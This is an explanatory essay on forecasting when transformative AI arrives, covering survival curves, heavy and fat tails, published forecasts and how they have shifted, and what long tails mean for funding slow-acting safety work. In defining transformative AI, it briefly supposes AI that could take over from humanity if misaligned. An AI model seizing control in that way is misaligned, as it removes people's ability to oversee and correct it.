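# Long-tailed AI timelines and the expected value of slow-acting safety work

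## Arrival dates as probabilities, and work that pays off late

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to change the course of civilisation. People who work on AI safety, which aims to keep such systems from doing catastrophic harm, use these forecasts to choose projects, because most projects help only if they finish before the AI arrives. Projects can take anywhere from months to decades, and one that needs thirty years does no good if the AI arrives in five. Forecasters often put substantial probability on dates decades away even when they think an early date more likely, so anyone choosing between fast and slow work has to decide how much weight to give a late arrival.

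Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. The first, ready within a year, is a detailed plan for reducing risk with techniques that engineers could apply today. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives this as an example of work that is most valuable if AI comes soon. The second is reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of the human germline, which the blogger tsvibt defends in *FAQ*, a 2026 essay on whether AI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help. The hope is that people born with far greater intelligence could work out how to make advanced AI safe, or find another way to handle it. tsvibt concedes that the method is almost useless if such AI comes within 15 years, since the children have to grow up first. Suppose the science and the growing up together take thirty years.

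Reprogenetics is an extreme case of a slow-acting intervention, meaning work that yields little if AI arrives within a few years and much more if it arrives later. An intervention's lag is the time between starting the work and its first substantial benefit. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, lists more ordinary examples in his March 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*: founding a research field, building a movement, completing a PhD, and advancing in a government career. He estimates that a book has a lag of about five years.

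### What a forecast contains

A forecast has to specify the event whose date it predicts. Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that brings civilisational change. Examples include AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it will probably be severely disrupted, which makes it the practical deadline for most work. The boundary is vague, and other writers draw it elsewhere. tsvibt writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a strong sense, a system likely to take over the world shortly after its creation. Two people who disagree about dates may therefore be forecasting different events.

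A timeline distribution assigns a probability to each possible arrival date. The one below is invented and much coarser than a real forecast, so that the sums are easy to check.

| Years until arrival | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of that date | 30% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Probability that AI is still to come afterwards | 70% | 55% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 0% |

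The mode is the single most likely date, here 2 years. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches one half. That total is 45% after year 6 and 60% after year 10, so the median is 10 years. The mean is the sum of each date multiplied by its probability, which comes to 20 years. The 10% chance of an 80-year wait contributes 8 of those 20 years. The distribution is right-skewed, meaning that most of the probability falls on early dates and the rest is spread over a long tail of later ones. In such a distribution, the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean.

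The bottom row of the table shows the survival probability, S(t), which is the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived t years from now. In this forecast, S(t) stays constant between year 20 and year 40, so S(30) is 25%.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. In *FAQ*, tsvibt works through an example with a constant hazard rate of 5%. Out of 100 possible futures, AI arrives in 5 during the first year and in 4.75 of the remaining 95 during the second. The first year is therefore the most likely arrival year, although the median wait is just under 14 years and the mean just under 20. The probability that transformative AI still has not arrived after thirty years, S(30), is 21%.

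Confusion between mode and median has already muddled public discussion of AI timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published a distribution for when AI will be as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, has its median in 2030 and leaves a tenth of its probability beyond 2050. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* objects that *The Washington Post* compared the forecasters' old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. On a right-skewed forecast, that comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. In the invented distribution above, a reader who saw the mode last year and the median this year would report a slip of eight years. The paper admits that the forecasters had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, was still relaxed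 about the distinction in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He said that the scenario describes what its writers thought most likely, and that one could debate whether for timelines that meant the median or the mode.

### Why a single date gives the wrong value

The expected value of a project is its average benefit over all the possible arrival dates, weighted by the probability of each date. Suppose one unit of benefit is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe. The funder's one-year plan delivers 1 unit whenever AI arrives. The thirty-year project delivers 10 units if AI arrives after year 30 and nothing if it arrives earlier. All these figures are invented, and they don't account for whether work does more good in a world where AI comes early. On the forecast in the table, the thirty-year project has a 25% chance of being ready in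 time, so its expected value is 2.5 units, compared with 1 unit for the one-year plan, and the funder should choose it.

A funder who plans for the median date reaches the opposite conclusion. If AI arrives in ten years, the thirty-year project is not ready and has no value. The same is true for the mode, 2 years, and the mean, 20 years. Each date accurately describes one feature of the forecast, but planning for any one of them ignores the quarter of the probability that gives the slow project all its value.

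The same habit can make slow work look better than it is. If the median arrival date is ten years away, a funder credits a project that takes eight years with its full benefit, though it has only a 55% chance of being ready in time. Ord used probabilities to value a book he might write. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within the five years the book would need, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He had earlier assumed there was no time left for another book, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

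The mean arrival date is the right one to use for one kind of project, where the benefit grows by the same amount each year until AI arrives. For example, if a fund buys one unit of benefit every year until then, its expected value is 20 units, because the mean is 20 years. Using the median would give 10. If the benefit starts late, speeds up or levels off, no standard summary of the forecast reliably gives the right value, so the funder has to work through the whole distribution.

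tsvibt applies this reasoning to the speed of a slow project as well as to its choice. Suppose that a plan is certain to save the world once complete, and that any AGI arriving earlier destroys it. Finishing in year 40 rather than year 50 then makes a difference only in the futures where AGI arrives between those dates. With a hazard rate of 5% that is about 5% of all futures, and with a hazard of 10%, which tsvibt regards as extremely aggressive, it is still about 1%. The general rule comes from tsvibt (2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*: a gain of n years is worth roughly n times the yearly probability of ruin around the completion date. Seen from today that yearly probability is about half a percent around year 45, well below the 5% hazard, because AGI has already arrived in most futures by then. Both suppositions favour the slow plan. If it had one chance in five of working,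 the 5% would shrink to 1%.

People do plan around single dates. A reader replying to the forum post *Enough about AI timelines* complained that they rely too heavily on a median year for AGI. When Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, asked what governments should do with such an uncertain forecast, Ord gave the example of a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town prepares only for evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

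### Thin, heavy and fat tails

The tail of a timeline distribution is its far right end, and its most important property is how quickly the survival probability shrinks over time. Three textbook curves, each with a median of ten years, show how this rate can differ.

| Chance that AI takes longer than | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% | practically zero |
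| Lognormal | 50% | 24% | 8% | 1% | 0.0002% |
| Power law | 50% | 33% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

On the exponential curve, the survival probability keeps halving every ten years because the hazard rate is constant. A tail that shrinks at least as fast as an exponential is thin, and one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential is heavy. The lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, has a heavy tail, and so does the power law. On both, the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, so the longer the world has waited, the less likely AI is to arrive in the coming year. The power law also has a fat tail, meaning one that shrinks only as a power of time. Far out on this curve, a wait ten times as long is about a tenth as probable.

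The lognormal and the exponential are almost the same at twenty years but differ tenfold at a hundred. A forecaster who has thought hard about the next two decades may have no opinion on which is right.

Authors use these words loosely, and many treat "fat" and "heavy" as the same thing. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, keeps "fat tails" for power laws and other extreme cases, uses "thick tails" for anything with more weight in its extremes than the bell curve, and avoids "heavy tails" and "long tails" because he finds them ambiguous. In discussions of AI timelines, "a long right tail" mostly means that the forecast puts substantial probability on dates far beyond the median, which is a much weaker claim than that the tail is heavy. The invented forecast in the first table has a long right tail because a quarter of its probability lies beyond thirty years, but it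 gives no probability to dates after year 80, so its tail is the thinnest possible. An exponential curve with a median of thirty years leaves 10% of its probability beyond a century, slightly more than the power law above. Whether slow work is worth doing can depend on how much probability lies between thirty and a hundred years from now, which can't be inferred from the name of the tail.

### What it means for late dates to dominate

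The question is whether the chance of a late arrival dominates the expected value of slow safety work. "Dominate" can mean several things here, and showing that the claim is true in one sense may not show that it is true in the others.

Late dates can supply most of a project's expected value. Of the 20 units expected from the fund that buys one a year, 6 come from the possibility of a forty-year wait and 8 from that of an eighty-year wait, so a quarter of the probability supplies 70% of the value. The share is 100% for the thirty-year project, as it would be for any project with that lag, even a very bad one. A high share shows where a project's value comes from, but not whether the project is worth funding.

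For a funder, it matters more whether late dates change which option ranks first. A funder can check this by removing dates beyond year 30 from the calculation. Without them, the one-year plan is worth 0.75 units and the thirty-year project is worth nothing. With them, the project leads by 2.5 units to 1, so late dates decide the ranking. If the project delivered 3 units instead of 10, it would be worth 0.75 units, all from late dates, and the plan would rank first either way. Late dates can also decide the ranking while supplying a minority of the value. For example, two projects might each deliver 10 units if AI arrives within thirty years, but 10 and 12 units respectively if it arrives later. Late dates would then supply less than a third of each project's value but account for the entire difference between them.

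Finally, "dominate" can mean that the tail is so fat that the expected value is infinite. A power law has a finite mean only if its exponent is greater than 1, a standard result that *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) sets out in an appendix. The exponent is the power of time by which the survival probability falls, and it is exactly 1 for the power law in the table above. The one-unit-a-year fund is worth 14.4 units on the exponential curve and 16.5 on the lognormal. On the power law it is worth 24 units if it closes after 100 years, 46 after 1,000 and 69 after 10,000, and its value keeps growing without limit the longer it stays open. A thin tail can also produce an infinite expected value if the benefit compounds faster than the survival probability falls. A project with an infinite expected value would outrank every project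 with a finite one, and two projects with infinite expected values could not be compared at all. In practice, an infinite result usually means that the calculation has left out a limit on the benefit. A unit here is a tenth of a percentage point off the chance of a catastrophe, and that chance cannot fall below zero, so no project can deliver more than 1,000 units. With that limit, the fund is worth about 46 units on the power-law curve.

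## How much probability forecasts put on late dates

Published forecasts of advanced AI agree more about the near future than the distant future. Several put a tenth of their probability before 2030, but the share they put after 2050 ranges from 6% to well over half. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about AI, and partly because they predict different events and make different assumptions about policy.

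Ord's full distribution for transformative AI, published in Forethought, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He therefore gives a one-in-ten chance that it arrives by about 2029 and a one-in-ten chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2126. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a computer model of AI progress, explains how Kokotajlo and Lifland each adjust its results, and gives their forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) adds a forecast by their colleague Brendan Halstead.

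Two surveys cover larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) polled 2,778 AI researchers. The AI Impacts survey was still the most recent large expert survey in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

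| Forecast | Event | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | After 2050 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, in Forethought, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | 2126 | ~33% | ~13% |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | around 2050 | 6–10% | – |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI that can do all of a leading company's coding | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 | ~22% | ~8% |
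| Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026 | The same, with progress as fast as is technically feasible | – | before 2030 | after 2034 | under 20% | – |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | before 2039 | ~2057 | after 2100 or never | ~60% | ~20% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2027 | 2047 | – | just under 50% | – |
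| AI researchers, AI Impacts, October 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2037 | 2116 | – | over 50% | over 50% |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, in AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AGI | – | 2030 | – | – | – |

The figures marked ~ for Ord and Lifland come from a smooth curve drawn through the median and the 90th percentile. The panel's come from a multiplication explained below. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts, and Manifold is a prediction market. Kokotajlo's figure for after 2050 is a range because Ord reads 10% off the published chart, while Kokotajlo himself put about 6% on no AGI by 2050.

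The funder's thirty-year project has about a 29% chance of being ready in time under Ord's forecast, about 50% under the expert panel's, and less than 10% under Kokotajlo's. This last chance is low enough to make the one-year plan the better choice.

Some people in the industry put almost no probability on late dates. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. He is unusual among those who publish forecasts. Ord points out that every 80% interval in Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates is at least fifty years wide.

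### Different events and different conditions

Lifland's and Halstead's rows are forecasts for what their group calls an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A company could reach that point before AI had changed much else. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was the start of 2035, two and a half years after his median for the Automated Coder. His 22% probability for dates after 2050 is therefore probably too low as a forecast for transformative AI.

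The median forecast in the AI Impacts survey differed by 69 years depending on how the question was worded. The combined answer was 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for when all human occupations would become fully automatable. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation needs economic deployment as well as capability, but the question was only about when machines could do the jobs. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers advice organisation's review of expert forecasts, published by 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have pictured humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. It adds that AI research and AI forecasting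 are different skills. If carelessness explains the gap, the survey is weak evidence about dates after 2100, which get more than half of the probability under the occupation wording and less than half under the task wording.

The Forecasting Research Institute's headline median of 2050 also needs converting before it can be compared with the others. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does, and the experts put 25% on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying each figure by 0.8, to account for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This moves the median to about 2057 and leaves 60% after 2050. The conversion is approximate, because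 the median expert may not be the same person on both questions. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

The panel's definition of AGI is strict too. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast date is also the date when panelists agree that a system qualifies, which might take them years. Questions about what a panel will conclude are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected that an earlier question of this type had not asked for a plain probability.

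Since August 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead have forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says their earlier forecasts were unclear about this assumption. Their documentation implied that they allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but they had given it little thought, and some had assumed the opposite. They now prefer the conditional forecast because they find it more informative than a guess at how much governments will slow AI progress.

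Forecasts of this kind exclude policy delays by design, so anyone deciding whether to fund slow work has to add them back. Suppose such a forecast puts 10% of its probability after 2050, and a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that regulation or a treaty would hold AI back past 2050 in the cases where it would otherwise have come earlier. The full probability of a date after 2050 is then 10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%, or 28%. Policy would account for 18 of those 28 percentage points.

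### How forecasters arrive at the tail

Ord states his distribution directly, and its late half is unusually spread out. His median of 12 years is four times his 10th percentile of 3 years, but his 90th percentile is a century away, more than eight times his median. On a lognormal curve the two ratios would be equal, and the 90th percentile would be 48 years away, in 2074.

Kokotajlo's chart has a similar shape on a shorter scale. Ord divides it by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Those shares imply a hazard rate of about 15% a year between 2029 and 2033 and about 10% a year between 2033 and 2037. From then until 2050 the rate averages 6% a year if 10% of the total probability remains after 2050, or 9% if Kokotajlo's own figure of 6% remaining is right. A falling hazard rate is typical of a heavy tail, but figures for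 much later dates would be needed to show whether this tail is heavy.

Stated probabilities can also change when forecasters reconsider them. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave early 2031 as a median for the full automation of AI research. After thinking more carefully, the commenter moved towards slightly later dates and remarked that these views were not very stable on reflection.

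The AI Futures Project starts from a model instead. The December 2025 version extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems, the length of coding task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecaster estimates the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates when AI will reach it, allowing for slower growth in computing power and for AI that speeds up its own development. Because most of these inputs are uncertain, each forecaster gives a range of values. Running the model many times with values drawn from these ranges produces a spread of arrival dates, which is the forecast.

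The model's makers trust the late part of that spread least. They suggest as a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far, and they would not confidently extrapolate this one for thirty years, although some runs of the model continue into the 2050s and beyond. Lifland therefore adjusted the results by hand. With his inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median less than two years later, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He moved the 90th percentile 23 years later, to 2085.

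Halstead did much the same in August. He thought the model's 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were overconfident, so he reduced them to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the probability of a date after January 2035. Kokotajlo adjusted in the other direction. By then the model had two more methods for estimating what an Automated Coder requires, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. He became slightly more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three. The update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the numbers.

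Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey described very little of the tail directly. Some gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, and others gave the years at which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The AI Futures Project notes that the two question formats produced very different answers. The analysts then fit a gamma curve to each person's few answers. This curve generalizes the exponential and also has a thin tail, so the choice of curve determines much of what the forecast implies about the far future.

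To illustrate the effect, suppose that in 2023 a researcher gives a 10% chance of AI within 4 years and a 50% chance within 24 years, which matches the survey's combined answer for machines that can do every task. Both curves below fit those two answers exactly.

| Curve fitted to the same answers | 90% by | Later than 2100 | Later than 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | about 2099 | 10% | 0.4% |
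| Lognormal | about 2167 | 20% | 8% |

The lognormal curve leaves twice as much probability after 2100 as the other curve, and about eighteen times as much after 2200. The researcher's answers don't favour either curve. A 90% date, which the survey requests from some researchers, would help distinguish the curves, but only up to that date.

Averaging many people's forecasts also lengthens the tail, because one forecaster's high probability on late dates stays in the average even if nobody else shares it. If one forecaster leaves 30% after some date and two others leave 3% each, the average is 12%, and 10 of those 12 points come from one person. Ord observes that individual researchers' answers to AI Impacts varied wildly and that the combined forecasts have 80% intervals stretching from years to centuries. He also thinks it would be reasonable to mix three 2023 forecasts of when AI could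 replace 99% of fully remote jobs, made by Kokotajlo, Erdil (a co-founder of Epoch AI with a much later median) and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Such a mixture reflects how much experts disagree, and its probability on late dates depends heavily on who is included.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) has the best record of individual revisions. It lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Some early entries are reconstructed from other statements, and the last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

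| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts earlier by decades, then later by a few years during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Lifland attributes his later dates in 2025 partly to corrections to the group's old model and partly to early results from the new one. The 2026 change followed faster progress in coding than either had expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. The August update moved their dates slightly earlier still.

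Forecasts on Metaculus fell even further. Ord cites a graph from 80,000 Hours in which the average forecast of the time until AGI drops from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The passage of time accounts for five years of that drop, but the expected date itself moved about forty years earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) cautions that a pooled forecast can shift when its participants change, even if nobody has changed their mind. It therefore tracks named individuals, and it finds the same turn towards later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026 among the AI Futures forecasters.

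The median dates in the survey of AI researchers also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years for machines that can do every task (from 2060 to 2047) and by 48 years for the automation of every occupation (from 2164 to 2116). AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in both years, so new wording can't explain much of the change.

As median forecasts have moved earlier, the probability on late dates has fallen too. In 2018 Kokotajlo put 30% on machines matching human intelligence by 2040, which left 70% for later dates or never. His December 2025 forecast puts at most 24% after the start of 2037, and so less than that after 2040. In 2021 Lifland put about a third of the probability after 2100. By the end of 2025 he put only a tenth after 2085, although for an easier milestone. A funder who had relied on either man's earlier forecast would have overestimated how much time slow-acting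 work was likely to have, judging by that man's later forecast.

It doesn't follow that today's tails are also too long. A forecaster who could tell which way the next revision would go should make that revision now. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* makes this argument, treating the pattern of past changes as evidence about future ones and therefore as a reason to update immediately. But it is hard to know which pattern to extend. Someone who extended the trend of 2025 would have expected later dates in 2026, but the two AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier.

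Readers can also infer little about a forecast's tail from a new median. When Lifland brought his median forward to about 2050 in July 2022, he noted that his forecast still had a fat right tail. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the forecast in both directions, which raised the probability he gave to AI taking decades longer.

Recent events can test a forecast's near-term predictions much better than its long-term ones. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a coding task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model from Anthropic. Experts who expect AGI around mid-century may therefore be underestimating the current pace of progress. But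 Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can forecast late dates for a different reason: they may expect AI to do well on benchmarks but doubt that benchmark results are good evidence of human-level ability. Fast progress on a benchmark is then only weak evidence against their forecast.

People can check a forecast of an early date when that date arrives. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Most people who might use the probability that Ord places after 2100 will not live long enough to check it this way, so they have to judge it by the reasons he gives.

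## Why uncertainty about the date produces a long right tail

Ord puts so much probability on late dates mainly because he thinks nobody has enough evidence to predict the date precisely. Mathematically, this kind of uncertainty lengthens a forecast's tail even when the forecaster is sure that the hazard rate is constant but doesn't know how high it is.

### Averaging over hazard rates

If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, the survival probability is

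S(t) = e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718 and t is the number of years from now. The rates here are continuous, so a hazard of 20% a year leaves e^(−0.2), or 82%, of the probability after one year rather than exactly 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same curve to the chance that an AI agent gets through a long task without failing, and points out that no other curve has the same median remaining time at every age. A forecaster who knew the rate would expect as long a wait after ten years without AI as on the first day.

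Now suppose that the forecaster thinks the rate is either 20% or 2% a year and finds the two equally likely. The survival probability is then the average of two curves:

S(t) = ½e^(−0.2t) + ½e^(−0.02t)

At thirty years the fast curve has fallen to 0.2% and the slow one to 55%, so S(30) is about 28%. A constant hazard equal to the average of the two rates, 11%, gives an S(30) of only 4%. A funder who used the average rate would understate the thirty-year project's chance of being ready in time by a factor of seven.

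The gap arises because errors in the two directions have very unequal effects. Lowering the rate from 11% to 2% raises the thirty-year survival probability by 51 percentage points, while raising it to 20% can lower that probability by at most 4 points, because it starts at only about 4%. For any spread of rates and any future date, the average survival probability is at least as high as the survival probability at the average rate, because e^(−λt) is a convex function of λ (Jensen's inequality).

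The two-rate forecast has a long tail but not a heavy one. After thirty years almost all the remaining probability belongs to the slow rate, and from then on the curve shrinks exponentially at 2% a year. A heavy tail requires some credence in rates arbitrarily close to zero. The gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown positive quantity, supplies it. It has two parameters: a, a plain number, and B, measured in years. The average hazard rate is a/B, and a smaller a means more uncertainty, since the standard deviation of the rate is the average divided by √a. Averaging the exponential curve over this distribution gives

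S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × [B^a λ^(a−1) e^(−Bλ) / Γ(a)] dλ = (B / (B + t))^a

where the integral runs over all positive rates, the square brackets hold the gamma density, and Γ(a) is the constant that makes the density total 1. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(B+t)λ), which leaves a gamma density with B + t in place of B, apart from a constant factor. That factor is the answer. Statisticians call the result a Lomax distribution, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (2018) derives its density in the same way, along with its hazard rate, a/(B + t). Far into the future S(t) falls as the power a of time, so the tail is fat. The power-law curve with a ten-year median, used earlier to illustrate fat tails, is the case where a is 1 and B is 10.

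The gamma row in this table uses a = 1.5 and B = 13.6 years, which gives about the same average rate and the same spread as the two-rate example.

| Chance that AI takes longer than | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 11% | 33% | 4% | 0.002% | practically zero |
| Either 20% or 2% | 48% | 28% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Gamma-distributed rate | 44% | 17% | 4% | 0.9% |

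Both kinds of uncertainty make the thirty-year figure several times larger, though by different amounts. The fat tail doesn't exceed the other tail until well after year 100, which is too late to matter for most projects.

Modest uncertainty about the date lengthens the tail much less. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020), a statistics paper on combining studies, shows how to find a and B from an expected waiting time and the uncertainty about it. For an expected wait of 20 years, give or take 50%, a is 6 and B is 100. The chance of waiting more than 30 years is then 21%, compared with 22% on an exponential curve with the same mean, and the chance of waiting more than 100 years is 1.6%, compared with 0.7%.

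### Learning from years without arrival

Every year that passes without transformative AI is evidence for the slower rates. In the two-rate example, the chance of no transformative AI within ten years is 14% under the fast rate and 82% under the slow one. By Bayes' rule, ten years without arrival raise credence in the slow rate from 50% to 86%. The expected remaining wait lengthens from 27.5 years to about 44, and the median from 9 years to 27. A thirty-year project started then would have a 47% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, compared with 28% for one started today.

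*A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) uses this kind of mixture to predict how long internet searches stay popular, and cites proofs that the mixture's overall failure rate falls with age. If the rate is gamma-distributed, waiting t years replaces B with B + t. The expected remaining time is then (B + t)/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, so it grows linearly with t. When a is 1.5, for example, each year of waiting adds two years to the expected remaining wait. *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (2018) uses this linear growth to decide how long a computer system should wait for a fault to clear by itself.

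Things that have lasted a long time often have a long future ahead of them, a tendency known as the Lindy effect. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this tendency arises even when the true hazard rate is constant or rising, as long as the size of the rate is uncertain. Many people assume that it needs a falling rate.

The jump to 86% assumes that the forecaster knows only that AI hasn't arrived. Real forecasters also see what current systems can do. Metaculus users shifted their predicted dates for AGI earlier by decades during years in which it did not arrive, because they gave more weight to the progress they saw than to AGI's absence.

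Laplace's rule of succession is the oldest way to forecast from years without success alone. It assumes at the start that every yearly chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, it puts the chance of success next year at 1/(n + 2). If the count begins in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop gave the field of AI its name, there had been 70 failures by the end of 2025. The chance of success in 2026 was then 1 in 72, and the chance of at least thirty more failures was 71/101, or 70%. This is the gamma result again, with a = 1 and B = 71. The median further wait is 71 years, but the expected wait is infinite. A commenter on *An Attempted Derivation of the Lindy Effect* explains that the mean doesn't converge because the starting assumption gives too much weight to rates near zero, though every percentile remains finite.

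The rule's obvious defect is that in 1956, before any failures, it would have given AI an even chance of success in the first year. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) replaced it with a family of rules that includes Laplace's as a special case. The user chooses the chance of success on the first trial, the date when trials began, what counts as a trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which corresponds to *a* and sets how firmly the user holds the first guess. Suppose the first-year chance in 1956 was 1 in 300, with one virtual success. After 70 failures, the yearly chance is 1 in 370, and the chance of thirty more failures is 92%, compared with 70% under Laplace's rule. Davidson also counted researcher-years and computing power as trials. When those inputs grow, each calendar year contains more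 trials, so AI becomes more likely to arrive in it.

Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that it had not arrived by 2020, and other plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* explains, the method doesn't examine how AI works, so forecasters should start from these figures and update on later evidence, much of which has pointed towards earlier dates. One of its readers rejected the whole approach because it isn't clear what counts as a "first trial" at building AGI. That objection counts against any particular percentage from the method, but it has less force against the long tail, because any wide spread of rates produces one, however a forecaster arrives at those rates.

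### Pooling forecasters who disagree

Ord's own argument in Forethought starts from expert disagreement rather than rates. Well-informed experts have disagreed about AI timelines for years, and he concludes that the right response is a broad distribution. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think the experts who disagree are very unlikely to have the better view, yet an equally good expert would have it half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and few AI researchers can judge, for example, what economists have learned from studying earlier waves of automation.

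The argument assumes that the experts are peers, with comparable skill and evidence. In *Shortening AGI timelines*, Todd (2025) argues that no one is expert enough to say when AGI will arrive, and that the different groups of forecasters each have their own weaknesses. That makes it hard to dismiss any group outright, but it is no reason to weight them all equally. A forecaster who has heard a rival's reasons and found a specific mistake in them can fairly give that rival less weight.

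Forecasts also have to be reasonably independent. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* raises the concern that many people defer to one another, so a consensus may rest on far fewer judgements than it appears to. For this reason, one commenter on Ord's Forethought essay, who gives even odds of fully automated AI research within five years, tries to leave other people's opinions out of published forecasts. Disagreement is a reason to widen a forecast at both ends, and including those opinions would push the commenter's median slightly later but also raise the probability of very early dates.

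Ord adds that even forecasters known for short timelines have wide distributions. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Ord, Wiblin questions how informative these tails are. The AI Futures Project has modelled fast scenarios in far more detail than slow ones, so the probability it gives to late dates may be little more than a guess. If forecasters have already lengthened their tails out of respect for people who disagree, averaging their forecasts counts the same disagreement twice.

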